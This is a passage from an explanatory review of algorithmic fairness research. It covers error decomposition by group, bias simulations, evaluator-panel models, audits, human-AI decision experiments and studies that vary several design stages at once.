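More examples from the same source could remove up to half of this gap, but reducing the noise requires better measurements, such as a blood test that distinguishes two illnesses with the same symptoms. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between the groups, a model without extra information can equalise their expected errors only if it has more bias or variance than the best predictor. Some fairness corrections therefore work by making predictions worse for the group that has the more accurate ones.

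Developers can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets, but noise and bias are hard to measure directly. Chen and colleagues therefore fit a curve to each group's error as the number of examples n grows:

error = α n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks towards zero with more data, and δ is what would remain.

One test of this approach used census records of 32,561 people and a model that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in missed high earners by 40%. With the full training set, the model still missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and the trend as the training set grew implied that a gap of about 4 points would remain however much data was added. The model also wrongly predicted that 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women earned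 more than $50,000, a gap of about 8 points that more data would hardly change.

Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the inputs explain men's managerial salaries better than women's, and that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help. In another test, on book reviews, they inferred from the data that more reviews of books by the less represented sex might remove the whole gap.

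This method takes the label as given, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in labels. It would not have flagged the hospital score that predicted cost, because the score's errors about cost were small for both races. The income example also involves a framing decision, the choice of $50,000 as the threshold. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) point out that this threshold in a widely used dataset is arbitrary and strongly affects how accurate models are for some groups.

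### Simulations with a known truth

In real records, nobody knows what the label would have been without bias. Simulations get around this by generating the truth first and then damaging it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a program, developed with colleagues, that has a separate setting for each kind of damage. In simplified form, a person's true score S and recorded score P are

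S = (effect of the person's circumstances) − hA + random variation

P = S − mA + random variation

where A is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The program turns each score into a yes or no by comparing it with an average. The setting h creates historical bias, a real difference in outcomes that past inequality has produced, and m creates measurement bias in the label. Another setting removes members of the group from the sample, starting with those who have the most resources. The framework also has a place for deployment bias, in the rule that turns a prediction into a decision, but the main experiments do not vary it.

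Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = … − (h + m)A, so the recorded labels determine only the sum of h and m. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which builds on this program, notes that the two biases on the label are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a bank's files show that women repay loans on time less often than men. Women may have lower incomes, or clerks may give men more leeway on deadlines. The repayment column alone cannot show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, but checking how clerks apply the deadlines could.

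The cause matters because the same repair has different effects. Baumann and colleagues tried deleting group membership from the inputs:

- When past inequality had lowered one group's real skills, and so its test scores, the deletion did nothing.
- When the test understated that group's skills, the deletion made the model less accurate and less fair, because the model had been using group membership to correct the scores.
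- When the repayment label was skewed, the deletion worked, because the remaining inputs were unbiased and gave the model no way to reproduce the gap between the groups.

When the labels were skewed, most other corrections equalised errors measured against the recorded outcome but not against the true one. A developer who saw only the records would have believed the corrections had worked.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, used a similar simulator to examine a theorem. Under the theorem, requiring equal error rates can recover the best classifier when a sample is missing many positive cases from a minority, provided that both groups truly have the same rate of positive cases. With 300 training examples, the corrected model agreed with the best classifier on 83.7% of test cases on average. Agreement rose to 94.2% with 3,000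 examples and 98.2% with 30,000. When the two groups had different true rates, the correction failed even with 30,000 examples. It also struggled with the other kinds of bias that the researchers injected.

Researchers can vary every stage in a simulation, but the settings they choose determine each stage's share of the disparity. Simulations can show that a division is possible in principle, or that two causes are indistinguishable, but not how large either cause is in a real hospital or bank. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) applies Baumann's generator to sequential decisions and has the same limit.

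### People who judge in sequence

These simulators generate data in detail but mostly put a fixed rule in place of the people who use a prediction. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models those people. It represents a procedure such as hiring as a "decision circuit", a series of stages at which evaluators score candidates. Each evaluator sees a candidate's true quality plus two errors: a lasting bias that may favour or disfavour a group, and noise that changes with every judgment. A stage can average the scores, take the highest, admit everyone above a set score or admit a fixed number of candidates. Admitted candidates go on to the next stage and may later become evaluators.

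Averaging removes noise but not the bias that evaluators share. If k evaluators have biases with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average bias is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k]

When evaluators' biases have a correlation of 0.9, a panel of twelve removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while its noise falls to 29% of one person's. The panel's decisions are therefore more consistent than one person's but almost as biased. Comparing two panels can't reveal a bias they share, because that bias makes them agree more. Arbuzov suggests measuring it by having evaluators repeatedly score cases with known answers.

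In Arbuzov's model, the last stage can increase or reduce disparity, depending on how the employer fills the panels before it. Applicants pass two panels of eight, and then either a third panel or a single executive makes the final choice. Arbuzov measures how much a group's share of hires varies from firm to firm. If panel members' biases are independent, replacing the third panel with an executive raises this spread from 8.4 points to 13.9. If their biases have a correlation of 0.8, the same change lowers it from 17.5 points to 15.0, though the firm also hires slightly worse candidates.

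A small bias can also reinforce itself. In a simulation, teams of twelve hired their own replacements, and members of some teams preferred applicants of their own type. After forty replacements, one type held at least three-quarters of the seats in 14.6% of teams without this preference and 64.8% of teams with a strong one.

Arbuzov offers mechanisms for 31 known patterns but compares the predicted size of only one with measurements, the disagreement between two committees that reviewed the same conference papers. The model predicted that one committee would reject 48.1% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and the actual figure was 49.5%. This result supports the model's structure but provides little evidence about bias, and nobody has estimated the model's bias settings from a real panel. The model's evaluators also don't communicate or learn, so it can't represent a recruiter who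 gradually comes to trust the software.

### What each kind of study leaves out

An audit of a finished system measures the disparity that people experience, but only as a total. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group through one input and penalise it through another, so the outcomes look equal. Biases at two stages can cancel in the same way. If a model scores one group 8 points too low and caseworkers add 8 points, the audit finds no disparity, and the gap appears when the agency replaces its caseworkers. Ferrara also warns that estimates for small groups, such as older women from one minority, vary so much by chance that audits report disparities that don't exist.

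Retraining experiments, including the one with hospital labels, can isolate the effect of framing or data because they involve no users. This also means they cannot show how many points of a gap will remain after a doctor makes a decision.

Experiments with users have the opposite limit, because the researchers fix the model. One example is the skin-disease classifier that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) also fixed the data. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole, using profiles that paired each criminal history with both Black and white men and women. Any difference in how participants treated the groups therefore came from the participants or how they responded to advice. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when they saw balanced AI recommendations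 with a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. The experiment can't show how the same people would decide with a real court's unequal records.

Even the measured effect of use depends on how the experiment is designed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who sees a score half the time may ignore it to be consistent. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the judge follows the score only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides the score in half the cases will find no effect, although the judge would follow every recommendation if the court provided the score in every case.

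Their model also allows judges to trust a score less when they see that it is wrong or too often recommends action. This means that "holding use fixed" has two possible meanings. If a new label improves a tool, the same doctors may follow it more closely. A researcher could keep the same doctors or keep their behaviour the same, and framing's share of the disparity will depend on which they choose.

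### Studies that change several stages

Few researchers have tried to measure such interactions. Black and colleagues' survey found that research concentrates heavily on statistical modelling and neglects other areas, including deployment, monitoring and the interactions between stages. Much of the modelling research proposes corrections rather than ways to find the cause. Black and colleagues suspect that the other stages attract less work because they offer fewer chances for novel mathematics. They also describe a division of labour in which researchers who study how people interact with computers identify problems, while algorithm specialists design the remedies. Daish and colleagues find a similar gap in research on people who work with AI, which has mostly tried to improve their accuracy rather than their fairness.

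Tracing a harm to its cause is difficult even for people who know the stages. In a classroom exercise that Black and colleagues ran, one group blamed a child welfare tool's harm to Black families on the tool's use of only three racial categories, which could not plausibly have caused it. Several groups simply blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more data.

Simson and colleagues come closest to varying several stages together. They predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance, using all 61,440 combinations of nine design decisions. The decisions included which racial groups to keep in the training data, which type of model to use and where to set the cut-off for action. For each combination, they measured the largest gap in error rates between racial groups.

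The way the researchers divided people between the training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation in this measure, the cut-off explained 8.1%, and the combination of the two explained another 31.3%. For example, selecting 10% of people gave the least fair results when the share of insured people was kept equal in both sets, but the fairest on average with any other split. A developer who tested the cut-off with only one kind of split could have misjudged its effect on fairness.

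These percentages describe how much the results varied across the options the researchers tried, not how many points of one system's gap each decision caused. The study also kept the same label throughout and had no human users. The size of the gap also depended heavily on how it was measured, so anyone who wants to divide it has to choose a measure first. The researchers tested each model in 28 ways, such as comparing all racial groups with each other or comparing only white people with everyone else. For 94.5% of the models, the gap varied by at least 0.9 across these tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Very small groups probably explain part of this, since one group made up about 0.01% of the data.

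Some of the studies described earlier varied two things at once, but their results can't be used to divide a disparity among the stages. The experiment with hospital staff varied both the model and the heatmaps, but it measured overall accuracy rather than a disparity between groups. The study of the cost-based score simulated other ways of filling the places, but it could not show how the same doctors would have responded to an illness score. Without that combination, nobody can calculate the effects of changing the stages in both orders.

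A study with all four combinations would also need to be large. Suppose each gap in the hospital table is measured independently, with a margin of error of ±5 points. The Shapley share for framing gives each gap a weight of one half, so its estimate of 12 points also has a margin of ±5 and would be fairly informative. The overlap between the repairs is 20 − 6 − 12 + 2 = 4 points, but this calculation gives each gap full weight, so the margin doubles to ±10. Reducing that margin to ±4 would take more than six times as many patients.
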